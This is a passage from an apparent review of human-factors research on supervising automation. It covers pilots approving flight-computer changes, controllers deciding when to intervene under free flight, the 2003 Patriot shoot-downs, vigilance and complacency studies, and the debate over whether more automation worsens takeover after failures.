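The designers made the computer delete the altitude limits when the runway changes because a change often means landing in the opposite direction, where the old limits no longer apply. The computer has no function for checking with the pilot whether this is the case, so it deletes the limits after every change of runway. A controller who has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway still expects it to keep to them. The pilot checks that the display shows the new runway and carries on. Unless somebody notices the deletion, the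 aircraft may then break an altitude limit that both the crew and the controller believe is still in force.

According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments in a regular pattern. They check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works fairly well when the automation does less than it should. A pilot who expects a new runway and doesn't see one knows that something is wrong. But when the automation does what the pilot expected and something else too, the pilot finds every expected indication and would notice the deleted limits only by looking for a change that nobody had requested.

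The flight computer made such a search difficult. It stores far more information than it can display at once, so a pilot has to think of a question and then remember which page holds the answer. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it. Olson blamed the layout, which was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

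Olson and Sarter therefore attribute the missed conflicts both to pilots' trouble predicting what the automation would do and to the automation's poor feedback about what it was doing. Strength in one of these areas can make up for weakness in the other. A pilot who knows that a new runway deletes the altitude limits will check them without prompting, and a display that flashes "altitude limits deleted" will alert a pilot who does not. Pilots miss the deletion when they do not know about it and the display does not draw attention to it.

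### What an approver has to know

For an approval to be informed, the pilot has to know more than the proposal's purpose. "Change to the right-hand runway" accurately describes what the pilot wants but omits the part of the action that could cause trouble. The pilot needs a list of everything that will change, including items the computer will remove. Marking those items with a colour or a sound would be better still, since a pilot under time pressure may not read the whole list. For a descent, Olson recommended a drawing of the vertical path, because people often find a picture easier to judge than several numbers they must combine in their heads.

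The pilot also needs to know the state of the aircraft and the mode of the automation, meaning which of its ways of working is active. A pilot cleared to descend to 12,000 feet can notice the error only by knowing that the aircraft is at 11,000. In January 1992 an A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg after the crew tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as a rate of descent, and the aircraft went down at 3,300 feet per minute. The crew was giving an instruction rather than approving one, but a pilot who approves a number without knowing the mode can make the same mistake.

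Olson wanted displays to show the reason for an action as well as the action. A pilot who knows the reason can spot a mistake that is not obvious from the action alone. For example, a display might explain that the computer had deleted the altitude limits because it assumed a landing in the opposite direction. A pilot who was moving to a parallel runway would then see at once that the assumption was false.

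Some proposals are too complicated for a pilot to assess even with good feedback. Olson described an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which a computer suggested flight plans. When the computer failed to account for where a storm was heading, pilots often followed its risky suggestions, although they had full authority to refuse them. Checking a plan properly would have meant redoing much of the computer's work, and a pilot who cannot do that has little choice but to accept the plan or reject it on a hunch.

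Airline procedures can require one pilot to confirm what the other has entered, but Olson cited research in which the second pilot caught relatively few errors because both pilots had much the same view of the situation and the automation. He suggested making more use of people outside the cockpit, such as air traffic controllers and airline dispatchers. They might catch an error that both pilots miss, although a controller cannot notice that a pilot has deleted an altitude limit until the aircraft's path reveals it.

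Combining several instructions into one approval reduces interruptions, but gives the crew more to understand before approving them. Martin and Dulchinos (2013), in *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*, reported that crews in a simulation took longer to respond to data link messages than to spoken ones. Crews made more errors and asked for clarification more often when messages were longer, and also when they received strategic clearances, which set out a plan for a stretch of the flight instead of one immediate manoeuvre.

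Olson argued that procedures should concentrate on catching errors while the crew is still instructing the automation, because pilots are poor at noticing them once it is flying. Procedures should also leave enough time for this check. He did not recommend dropping consent, and an approval step is a natural place to check for errors.

Designers of data link have had to decide how much of the work to leave with the pilot. *En Route Data Comm, Not Ready for Prime Time?* (AINonline, 2017) reports that crews were by then receiving digital clearances at 55 US airports, and that one of the main open questions about extending the service to aircraft en route was "push-to-load", which puts a clearance into the flight computer without any typing. There is a strong case for push-to-load because incorrect entries are a common cause of deviations from controllers' instructions. A loaded clearance would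 have contained the right beacon for Cali. But a pilot who no longer types the clearance has one less reason to read it closely, so the display has to prompt the attention that typing used to require.

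## Management by exception in air traffic control and weapons

The idea of leaving work to others and stepping in only when something is wrong is older than automation. Taylor (1903), an American engineer who wanted to make factory management systematic, called it the exception principle in *Shop Management*. He contrasted it with the habits of a manager who has a mass of detail pass over his desk and believes this keeps him in close touch with the business. Under the exception principle, an assistant first goes through the reports and points out whatever is much better or much worse than past averages or standards. The manager can then review the state of the business in a few minutes and spend more time on policy and on judging the people under him.

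Taylor was writing about what managers should read, but his principle also means that work continues unless the manager objects. Billings kept this default when he applied the term to cockpit automation.

Dekker and Woods (1999) recount in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* that engineers adopted management by exception in the mid-1970s, together with supervisory control. A computer replaced Taylor's assistant, processing the data and flagging anything unusual. Taylor's manager read about work that was mostly finished and could correct this week's waste next week, but the supervisor of a chemical plant or an aircraft has to act while the trouble is still developing.

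It was also unclear what counted as an exception. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that the management literature contained very little on the question, and proposed defining an exception as "a significant change with an identifiable cause". This definition works for a column of figures, but a supervisor cannot use it to determine whether somebody is already dealing with the change.

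Supervisors at the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens ran into that problem. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report by the European Coal and Steel Community on a rolling mill there, where new computers controlled the process. The supervisors could see little of what the automation was doing, and the process was so complex that they had trouble finding the source of a fault. They often did not know whether, when or how to respond to a deviation. The computers might already be correcting it, and a manual adjustment might interfere. A manager in Taylor's factory could have asked the foreman what he was doing about a problem, but these supervisors could not ask the computers, and they frequently left problems to grow.

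### Before, during and after an action

As with the airliner's change of route, a person who manages by exception may be able to stop an action before it starts, interrupt it while it is under way, or reverse it afterwards. A veto before the action rests on a forecast, while someone who interrupts the action can see how it is going but must take over a process already under way. The person knows most about what went wrong by the time a reversal is possible.

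The evidence for intervening therefore tends to improve as the opportunity to help shrinks. Theorists of supervisory control had long recognised this trade-off, but Dekker and Woods thought existing theories included too little about how a person is supposed to decide. They used air traffic control to study this decision.

### Testing a system that did not exist

In the 1990s, aviation planners in the United States proposed free flight, and Europe was considering similar ideas. Pilots would choose their own course, altitude and speed, and would take more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft, using satellite navigation and electronic alert zones. This would spread traffic away from the crowded airways between cities. Controllers would stop directing every aircraft and step in only if a manoeuvre might interfere with other traffic, an area became too busy for free routing, or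 safety required restrictions.

Management by exception in free flight is mostly management by override. Aircraft adjust their paths continually, so the controller often has no single announced action to veto. The controller has to decide when to take back authority that pilots already have.

No such system existed for Dekker and Woods to observe, and waiting for one would have made its design harder to change. They used the future-incident method, in which researchers invent a failure or near miss that could happen under the proposed rules and ask experienced practitioners to deal with it. Their incidents included radio failures, clear-air turbulence, thunderstorms, a loss of cabin pressure and a priority request for air-to-air refuelling, all of which could occur in any air traffic system. Controllers, pilots, dispatchers and airline safety officers from several countries helped devise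 the incidents but did not take part in the studies.

In the study they describe in detail, Dekker and Woods brought together four working air traffic controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, an airline pilot with 32 years and a flight dispatcher with 10. A dispatcher plans and follows an airline's flights from the ground. The participants first learned the new rules from imitation pages of future controllers' handbooks and official circulars. They then gathered round a single static picture of a future radar screen while a researcher explained the traffic as one controller would to another at a change of shift. Next, the researchers introduced the failure and asked the group to solve it together. The participants drew proposed movements on the picture and argued aloud, and the researchers transcribed the video recordings. There was no time limit, because the researchers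 wanted to bring out as many solutions and complications as possible.

### A silent aircraft in crossing traffic

In this incident, two streams of traffic crossed, and one aircraft began transmitting the code for a radio failure. Its altitude reporting and collision avoidance equipment may also have failed. Just before losing radio contact, the crew had reported starting a climb. The flight plan's destination was the aircraft's home base, so it might continue to the maintenance hangars there or land at the nearest suitable airport.

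The group first tried to establish where the aircraft was and what it would do. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but a controller pointed out that it could now be at 37,000. One controller expected it to go to the nearest suitable airport. Another expected it to fly to the point where its approach began and circle there until its planned arrival time, but the pilot doubted that most crews would do that. Somebody suggested asking the airline's dispatchers, who might know from engine data whether the aircraft was climbing, but somebody else objected to the coordination this would take.

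The controllers then considered how to intervene. The boldest proposal was to take direct control of all the approaching aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others protested that taking responsibility for all those aircraft at once would be "a mad scramble", and that five miles might be twice the distance needed. A milder proposal was to let the pilots carry on but have them each announce every manoeuvre beforehand, as the free flight rules required. One controller said he would not have time to listen to them all during an emergency.

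The group then considered controlling only the aircraft at the front of the stream. But nobody could tell what the aircraft behind them would do, and mixing controlled and uncontrolled aircraft might bring aircraft too close together. Broadcasting a warning seemed no better, because the controllers could not say where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, since they did not have the information. Another suggested that the approaching pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision avoidance displays. This was unlikely to help, because those systems need the other aircraft's altitude to choose between a climb and a descent, and the silent aircraft had possibly stopped reporting it.

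### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods use this kind of case to distinguish anomalies from exceptions, which earlier writers on supervisory control had treated as the same thing. An anomaly is process behaviour that departs from a standard or from what people expect. An exception is a judgement about how well others are handling the situation, or will be able to handle it as it develops.

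The controllers knew from the first minute that the radio failure was an anomaly, but they could not tell whether it was also an exception. If the approaching crews were going to steer well clear of the silent aircraft, the controllers had no reason to interfere. Two aircraft on converging paths are also an anomaly, but not an exception if one crew has already begun to descend out of the way.

An instrument can detect many anomalies, but a supervisor who has to judge how others are coping needs to know what they have noticed, what they intend and how much room to act they have left. Dekker and Woods cite research in which effective supervisors sought out information about the process and the people managing it instead of waiting for reports of trouble. Taylor's manager, by contrast, had an assistant who spared him the detail.

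### The double bind

The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from them. They disagreed on all three. The other incidents in the series confirmed that these decisions depended on one another. An early intervention had to include many aircraft because the controllers did not yet know which ones the problem would affect. That meant more work for the controllers, delays for traffic that might never have been in danger, and resistance from pilots who saw no reason for the restriction. If the controllers waited until they knew which aircraft were at risk, they had time to deal with only a few and had to give those detailed instructions, while the rest kept choosing their own paths through the same airspace.

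Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify, but if controllers wait until they understand what is going on, it may be too late to do anything useful.

They do not expect training to remove the difficulty, and think experience may even teach the wrong lesson. When controllers intervene early and nothing bad happens, they cannot tell whether the intervention prevented an accident or was unnecessary. After enough apparently needless interventions, they may start waiting longer, until a near miss frightens them into stepping in early again.

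The study was limited to six people discussing a still picture, with no comparison group working under the existing rules. Some of the trouble came from the radio failure, which is awkward in any system. The researchers also chose incidents likely to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often a free flight controller would be in this position. However, the participants had unlimited time and one another's help, and a controller on duty would have less of both. The logic of the double bind also does not depend on the number of participants, because it applies wherever evidence builds up slowly and the options for acting on it run out.

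In another incident, however, the controllers found that telling all the aircraft which area to avoid was enough, and took less work than giving each one a route. The pilots could still choose their own paths, and the controllers did not need to know each pilot's plans. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to provide for such partial interventions, which the proposed communication systems would have had to support.

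### Why an alarm comes too early or too late

An obvious remedy is to have a computer decide when the controller should step in. The free flight planners were working on triggers for this, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a measure of traffic density.

Suppose two airliners approach each other head-on at 480 knots each, closing the gap by 16 nautical miles a minute. If an alarm sounds ten minutes before they would meet, they are still 160 miles apart. Most crews would have resolved the conflict long before it became dangerous, so the controller either interrupts them unnecessarily or learns to ignore the alarm. If the alarm sounds one minute before they would meet, they are 16 miles apart, and the controller has that minute to find out what both crews are doing, choose a manoeuvre and get the instruction through.

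An intermediate alarm setting doesn't solve the problem, because the right moment to alert the controller depends on whether the crews have seen each other, whether one aircraft is already turning, and how busy the controller is. The alarm measures distance or density, so it detects anomalies, but the controller needs to hear about exceptions. Dekker and Woods add that the alarm cannot use what the controller knows about the situation.

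An alarm of this type also splits the work badly, because the machine does everything until the alarm sounds and the person does everything afterwards. A controller may see exactly what is wrong with the computer's solution and still be unable to correct it without taking over by hand.

Dekker and Woods recommended that the computer keep the supervisor informed of how much it is having to do to hold the situation within limits. A controller who saw the computer needing sharper and sharper turns to keep two streams apart could ask why, and perhaps make a small change, well before the computer ran out of options. They did not test such a display. It would also take up attention, judging by the controllers' irritation at the thought of constant announcements. To limit this, they proposed displays that show patterns a person can take in at a glance and indicate what could happen next.

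### The Patriot batteries in 2003

A missile crew has far less time to act than an air traffic controller does under free flight. The Patriot is a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two ways of operating it. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, which is management by consent. In automatic mode, which is management by exception, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the interceptor in flight, but cannot reverse an interception.

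Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Early studies, including Hawley's, led the Army to advise against using the automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984. The advice changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the Gulf War of 1991.

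The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the aircraft began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The battery crew's radar screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply.

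The crew had about one minute to decide, and launched. The board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so its lack of response looked the same as an enemy's. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

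The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the traffic. The Ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two identification modes that could have helped. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a story on a US military news site, US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules.

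It is less certain that the crew was managing by exception. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls Patriot a "management-by-exception system" and, citing an Army air defence command, writes that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe both shoot-downs as "believed to be" in automatic mode. But in the Ministry's account, the crew made the decision and launched the missile, and had a minute to do so. The minute may be the whole interval after the symbol appeared, and the ten seconds the part of it left for a veto, but none of these sources reconciles the two times. The Tornado shoot-down is good evidence of how little a crew can check in a minute, but weaker evidence about vetoes, because the crew may have actively approved the shot.

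The Patriot's mode is clearer in the case of the F/A-18 it hit in April. After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley writes, batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

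The standby setting was an improvised form of consent, but the order that prepared the launchers also gave permission to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

The Washington Post (2004) reported US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Extra observers add little if they rely on the same faulty information, as with the two pilots in a cockpit who share the same view of the automation.

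Cummings also blames confusing and often incorrect displays and a lack of training. More broadly, she suggests that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do and feel that the machine is in charge. This is plausible when a weapon fires because the operator did nothing, but she offers it as an argument, not as a finding about the Patriot crews. The inquiries give more ordinary explanations, namely that the crews believed they were under attack and that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

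The Defense Science Board (2005) considered the shoot-downs in light of how much friendly traffic there was. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching the sky, even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, which would be needed against heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

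### When waiting is the danger

The same report contains much of the case for automation in missile defence. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to the MIT slides, one type of Iraqi missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, and detection, identification and interception all have to happen within that time. Hawley criticises the automatic mode but considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for a person to direct each step.

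A large attack makes approval even harder. If twenty missiles arrive together and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes more than three minutes after the first. Hawley warns that operators who supervise too closely in such an attack can be overwhelmed, and that people can trust automation too little as well as too much. A similar argument supports automatic recovery systems in aircraft, which take control to avoid a crash.

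The two errors also differ in the harm they could cause. According to estimates in the MIT slides, failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths if a missile got through, while a wrong launch could bring down a friendly aircraft with fewer than ten people on board. This difference favours firing on doubtful evidence, but only if the target is reasonably likely to be a missile. When there are thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, a rule that allows firing on doubtful targets endangers many more allies than it would in a mass attack.

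The argument for management by exception in air traffic control is mainly about scale. If one controller has to direct every aircraft in a sector, traffic can grow only as fast as authorities can add controllers and split the airspace into smaller sectors. The free flight planners expected controllers to have less routine work and more time for the cases that needed them, and thought that control centres might manage with fewer staff. Requiring approval for each change of path would keep the existing limit on traffic growth. Participants in the silent aircraft study indirectly supported this point, since they did not believe they could cope even with pilots' announcements.

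Dekker and Woods object that routine work would fall most when the controller already had time to spare, and that difficult cases would become harder. A planner who expects to need fewer controllers therefore has to allow for the worst hour of the day as well as the average one.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, replaced management by exception with a strict form of management by consent. Batteries could no longer fire, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation from the Air Force. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for this, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. The batteries fired no more missiles during the campaign. No further ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

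## How monitoring automation affects attention and takeover

A Patriot crew or a free flight controller spends most of a shift watching for something that has gone wrong, and a person who approves each action also has to notice when a proposal is wrong. During the Second World War, psychologists began to measure how well people keep watch. Radar operators in aircraft hunting submarines searched a screen for hours for one small echo, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long they could keep it up.

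### Rare signals on a blank dial

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, published the best-known study of sustained monitoring in 1948. He had servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps, with a hundred steps to a full turn. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped a double step, and the man had to press a key. Each watch lasted two hours.

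The men missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The rate then rose slowly to about 28% by the end of the watch. Researchers call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Most of it occurred within the first hour, so cutting a four-hour watch to two hours would do little to prevent it.

Mackworth also found that men sustained their performance much better when they alternated half an hour at the clock with half an hour's rest, or when they learned after each signal whether they had caught it. Few supervisors of automation get such feedback. A controller who overlooks a conflict that two pilots then resolve may never find out about it.

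The clock test involved no automation, and its numbers do not apply directly to people who supervise machines. A double step came every two and a half minutes on average, whereas a good autopilot may go months without a serious fault. A double step was also plainly an error to anyone looking, but a supervisor may look at a wrong action and think it is right, as did the pilots who accepted a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them.

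### Relying on a steady machine

Mackworth's men had no other work, but most operators do. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied how people monitor automation while doing other tasks. In their 1993 experiment, 24 volunteers did three jobs at once on a computer that simulated a cockpit. They kept a drifting marker on target with a joystick, managed the fuel in several tanks, and monitored automation that checked the engine gauges and corrected faults. The automation missed some faults, which the volunteers had to catch themselves.

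For some volunteers, the automation caught the same share of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 out of 16 or 9 out of 16. For the others, it alternated between those two rates from block to block. Volunteers caught 82% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability varied, and 33% when its reliability was constant. Whether the constant automation had the higher or the lower rate made little difference, which suggests that people relaxed as much because the automation was steady as because it was accurate.

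In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and the constant group did poorly because of how they divided their attention. They had to work the joystick and fuel tanks continually, while the gauges seemed to need no attention.

Researchers call this complacency, but the word implies a fault of character that the experiment did not establish. If a machine catches seven faults in eight and looking away from the joystick task hurts performance on it, checking the gauges less often may be a reasonable use of limited attention. Whether 33% was too low depends on the consequences of missing a fault, and there were none in the laboratory.

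The experiment also made failures unusually frequent, with at least two missed faults every ten minutes, and gave people no way to predict them. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation, has conceded that this is a common weakness, including in his own research. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, who quote him, participants in most studies face a fixed number of random failures, so they can learn only how often the machine fails. In aviation and defence settings, Loft saw operators learn when it was likely to fail and when they would have to step in. An experienced supervisor might therefore check less overall than a volunteer and still look at the right moments, but this knowledge does not help with a kind of failure that nobody has met before.

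### Slower to take over

After noticing that automation has failed, someone has to take over its work. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied this takeover by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using rules drawn from human specialists. The conditions ranged from deciding without help to full automation. In intermediate conditions, the system acted only with the participant's consent, or acted unless the participant vetoed it. After working reliably for a period, the expert system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

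People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Awareness fell as automation rose, but it fell less when participants kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route compares distances and delays and remembers some of them, while someone reading a recommended route may take in only the recommendation.

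Participants had only the navigation task, so they could not have neglected it for another, as Parasuraman's volunteers did. This suggests a separate cause. In his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Wickens attributes poor responses to failure to a combination of complacency and the loss of the generation effect, people's tendency to remember actions better when they came up with them themselves. A supervisor could therefore watch the display diligently and still understand less than someone doing the work.

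Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) had 18 air traffic controllers either control or only monitor simulated free flight traffic at moderate and high density. The researchers measured how accurately and how early the controllers detected conflicts, how they accepted and handed off aircraft, their perceived workload, and their memory of aircraft positions. Controllers detected conflicts less well when they only monitored, and also when traffic was heavy. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep authority for separating aircraft. Dekker and Woods had raised a similar concern after asking six people to discuss a still picture, and this experiment supports it with measured performance.

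In another simulation, en route controllers worked four 30-minute scenarios, sometimes controlling traffic and sometimes monitoring it. When monitoring, they felt less busy and had lower situation awareness, which fell further as traffic grew, but they believed their awareness had not changed. If the same is true of other supervisors, managers cannot find out whether people are still keeping track of a process by asking them.

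People sometimes detect failures sooner when they monitor automation than when they do the work themselves. MITRE's *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on people who passively watch automated systems, covers a 1977 experiment by Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry in which 15 professional pilots flew landings in simulators. The pilots noticed a fault sooner in a part of the approach the autopilot was flying than in one they were flying by hand. Landing in poor visibility takes so much attention that a pilot at the controls may have little left for checking the instruments. Handing over part of the work can therefore improve detection if the work was overwhelming and the pilot uses the spare attention to watch. Any loss of understanding from monitoring may appear only when the pilot has to take over.

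### The work that is left

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied operators in process plants, explained in her 1983 article "Ironies of automation" that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Operators therefore end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, usually the hard ones.

The tasks left to people in automated systems include monitoring and taking over. The National Research Council gave the usual justification in 1997, that no designer can foresee every circumstance and people adapt better to surprises. Bainbridge accepted the need for a person in the system but doubted that the person could do what the designer expected. Citing Mackworth, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very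 little happens on it. She added that an operator cannot properly check a computer that uses more data and decides faster than a person can, and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Taking over is difficult too. Manual skill fades without practice, so an operator who has mostly monitored for years is slower and clumsier at the controls than before. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reported that plant operators sometimes came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time, and the process is already behaving abnormally.

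Automation can also hide trouble until it is serious. If a pipe slowly leaks, a controller that opens a valve a little further each hour keeps the pressure steady, and the operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open. Skraaning and Jamieson report that the airline incidents Randall Mumaw collected include Air Transat flight 236, in which an automatic system hid a component's failure. The aircraft was leaking fuel over the Atlantic in 2001, and automatic transfers from another tank helped hide the growing imbalance between its wings.

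Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get almost no practice with a system that almost never needs help. She argued from experience with process plants and reported no new experiment, but her argument leads to testable predictions. Better automation should make routine work go better and takeover go worse, and researchers have since measured both.

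### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, as Wickens's model defines them. They were testing for a pattern Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Few of the original articles reported how large their effects were, so the team compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For example, in an experiment with three degrees of automation, tau is +1 if performance improved significantly at each step, and about +0.82 if the highest degree beat the other two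 and those two tied.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results of the separate experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 | Better with more automation in 12, no relation in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, no clear effect in 3, better in 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no effect in 4, higher in 2 |
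| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no effect in 4, higher in 2 |

The benefit to routine work is the best-supported result. The losses in awareness and takeover are statistically significant but less consistent, and the reduction in workload narrowly missed significance. Ranking also discards the size of an effect, so a one-second delay after a failure counts as much as a ten-second delay. An experiment with too few participants to detect a real difference is treated as showing no difference.

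The team then looked for a point on the scale where the losses begin. They used the six experiments that compared automating only the gathering and analysis of information with also automating the choice of action. Across that boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the machine takes over some or all of the choosing, and suggested the generation effect as the reason.

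Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six behind the −0.90 figure measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team ran both. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis with a little supporting evidence, too little for designers to treat it as an established threshold.

Endsley and Kiris suggested that medium levels of automation were the best choice. The 2014 team disagreed, because each step up in automation seemed to improve routine work but also increase the risk at takeover. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeover is a serious concern. They found no sign that the number of tasks people had to do, their expertise or the clarity of the display changed this pattern, although they thought their sample was too small to rule out an effect of displays.

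The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four and found little sign of the trade-off. With more automation, routine performance got worse in one experiment, did not change in two, and improved in the fourth. But three of the four did not measure performance after a breakdown, so they are weak evidence against the model's predictions about breakdowns, which matter most for safety.

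### Nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning had better evidence of their own from realistic nuclear plant simulators. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalysed four older studies from the international Halden research programme in Norway and the French utility EDF.

In the first experiment, from 2009, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data, video recordings, interviews and an expert observer's notes for moments when a crew had lost track of the process. They narrowed these to 17 probable cases, which specialists examined. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur. The experiment varied staffing, displays and scenario complexity but did not include a less automated plant for comparison, so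 it can show that crews coped with high automation but not whether they would have coped better with less.

Another study, from 1998, tried to assign levels of automation to six realistic scenarios. Jamieson and Skraaning later recalculated the levels from records of what the automatic devices had done, and could justify almost any classification depending on what they counted.

The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of an operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The sample was evidently very small, and the participants worked alone and were free to ignore the computer. The researchers reported that most were engineers, not licensed operators.

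*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the last and strongest study in full. Licensed crews tested a plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure at four levels of automation, starting from manual. Their situation awareness rose with automation, although the model predicted it would fall. Workload did not change, and neither did performance when a valve failed to close. The only result that fitted the model was that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased.

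Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the automated procedure system kept working. A working aid for managing faults could well help a crew manage one. Testing the model would require the procedure system to break down or recommend a wrong step.

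They also disputed the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that the study, with eight crews in each condition, might have been too small to detect a real difference, and that it had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. Finally, they thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given the operators' own ratings too little weight.

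The objection about the valve seems right about takeover. It does not refute the finding on awareness, since the model predicts that awareness declines while the automation is still working. That finding depends on whether the questions measured awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the questions in 2018, pointing out that the same measure responded to differences between scenarios in another Halden experiment. On the ratings, the critics have a point about consistency, but people can misjudge their own awareness too, as did the controllers who thought theirs had not changed.

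*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, used three aviation safety events to argue that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. Automation can also fail people when a faulty sensor misleads it, when it works outside the conditions it was designed for, or when it changes mode without the crew noticing. Of the fifteen commentaries that followed, one argued that the nuclear study's flaws left its conclusion unsupported, and another recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data favour the absence of an effect. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson reported that none of the fifteen defended the failures that experimenters usually stage as representative of real ones.

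According to the rejoinder, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automation in cars and could match 93 automation failures to Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, but only two studies used a systemic failure, such as a misleading sensor. So the laboratory evidence on takeover comes mostly from a few kinds of failure, and the nuclear evidence comes from a failure of the plant. Neither side has tested trained crews with an aid that fails after long, reliable service.

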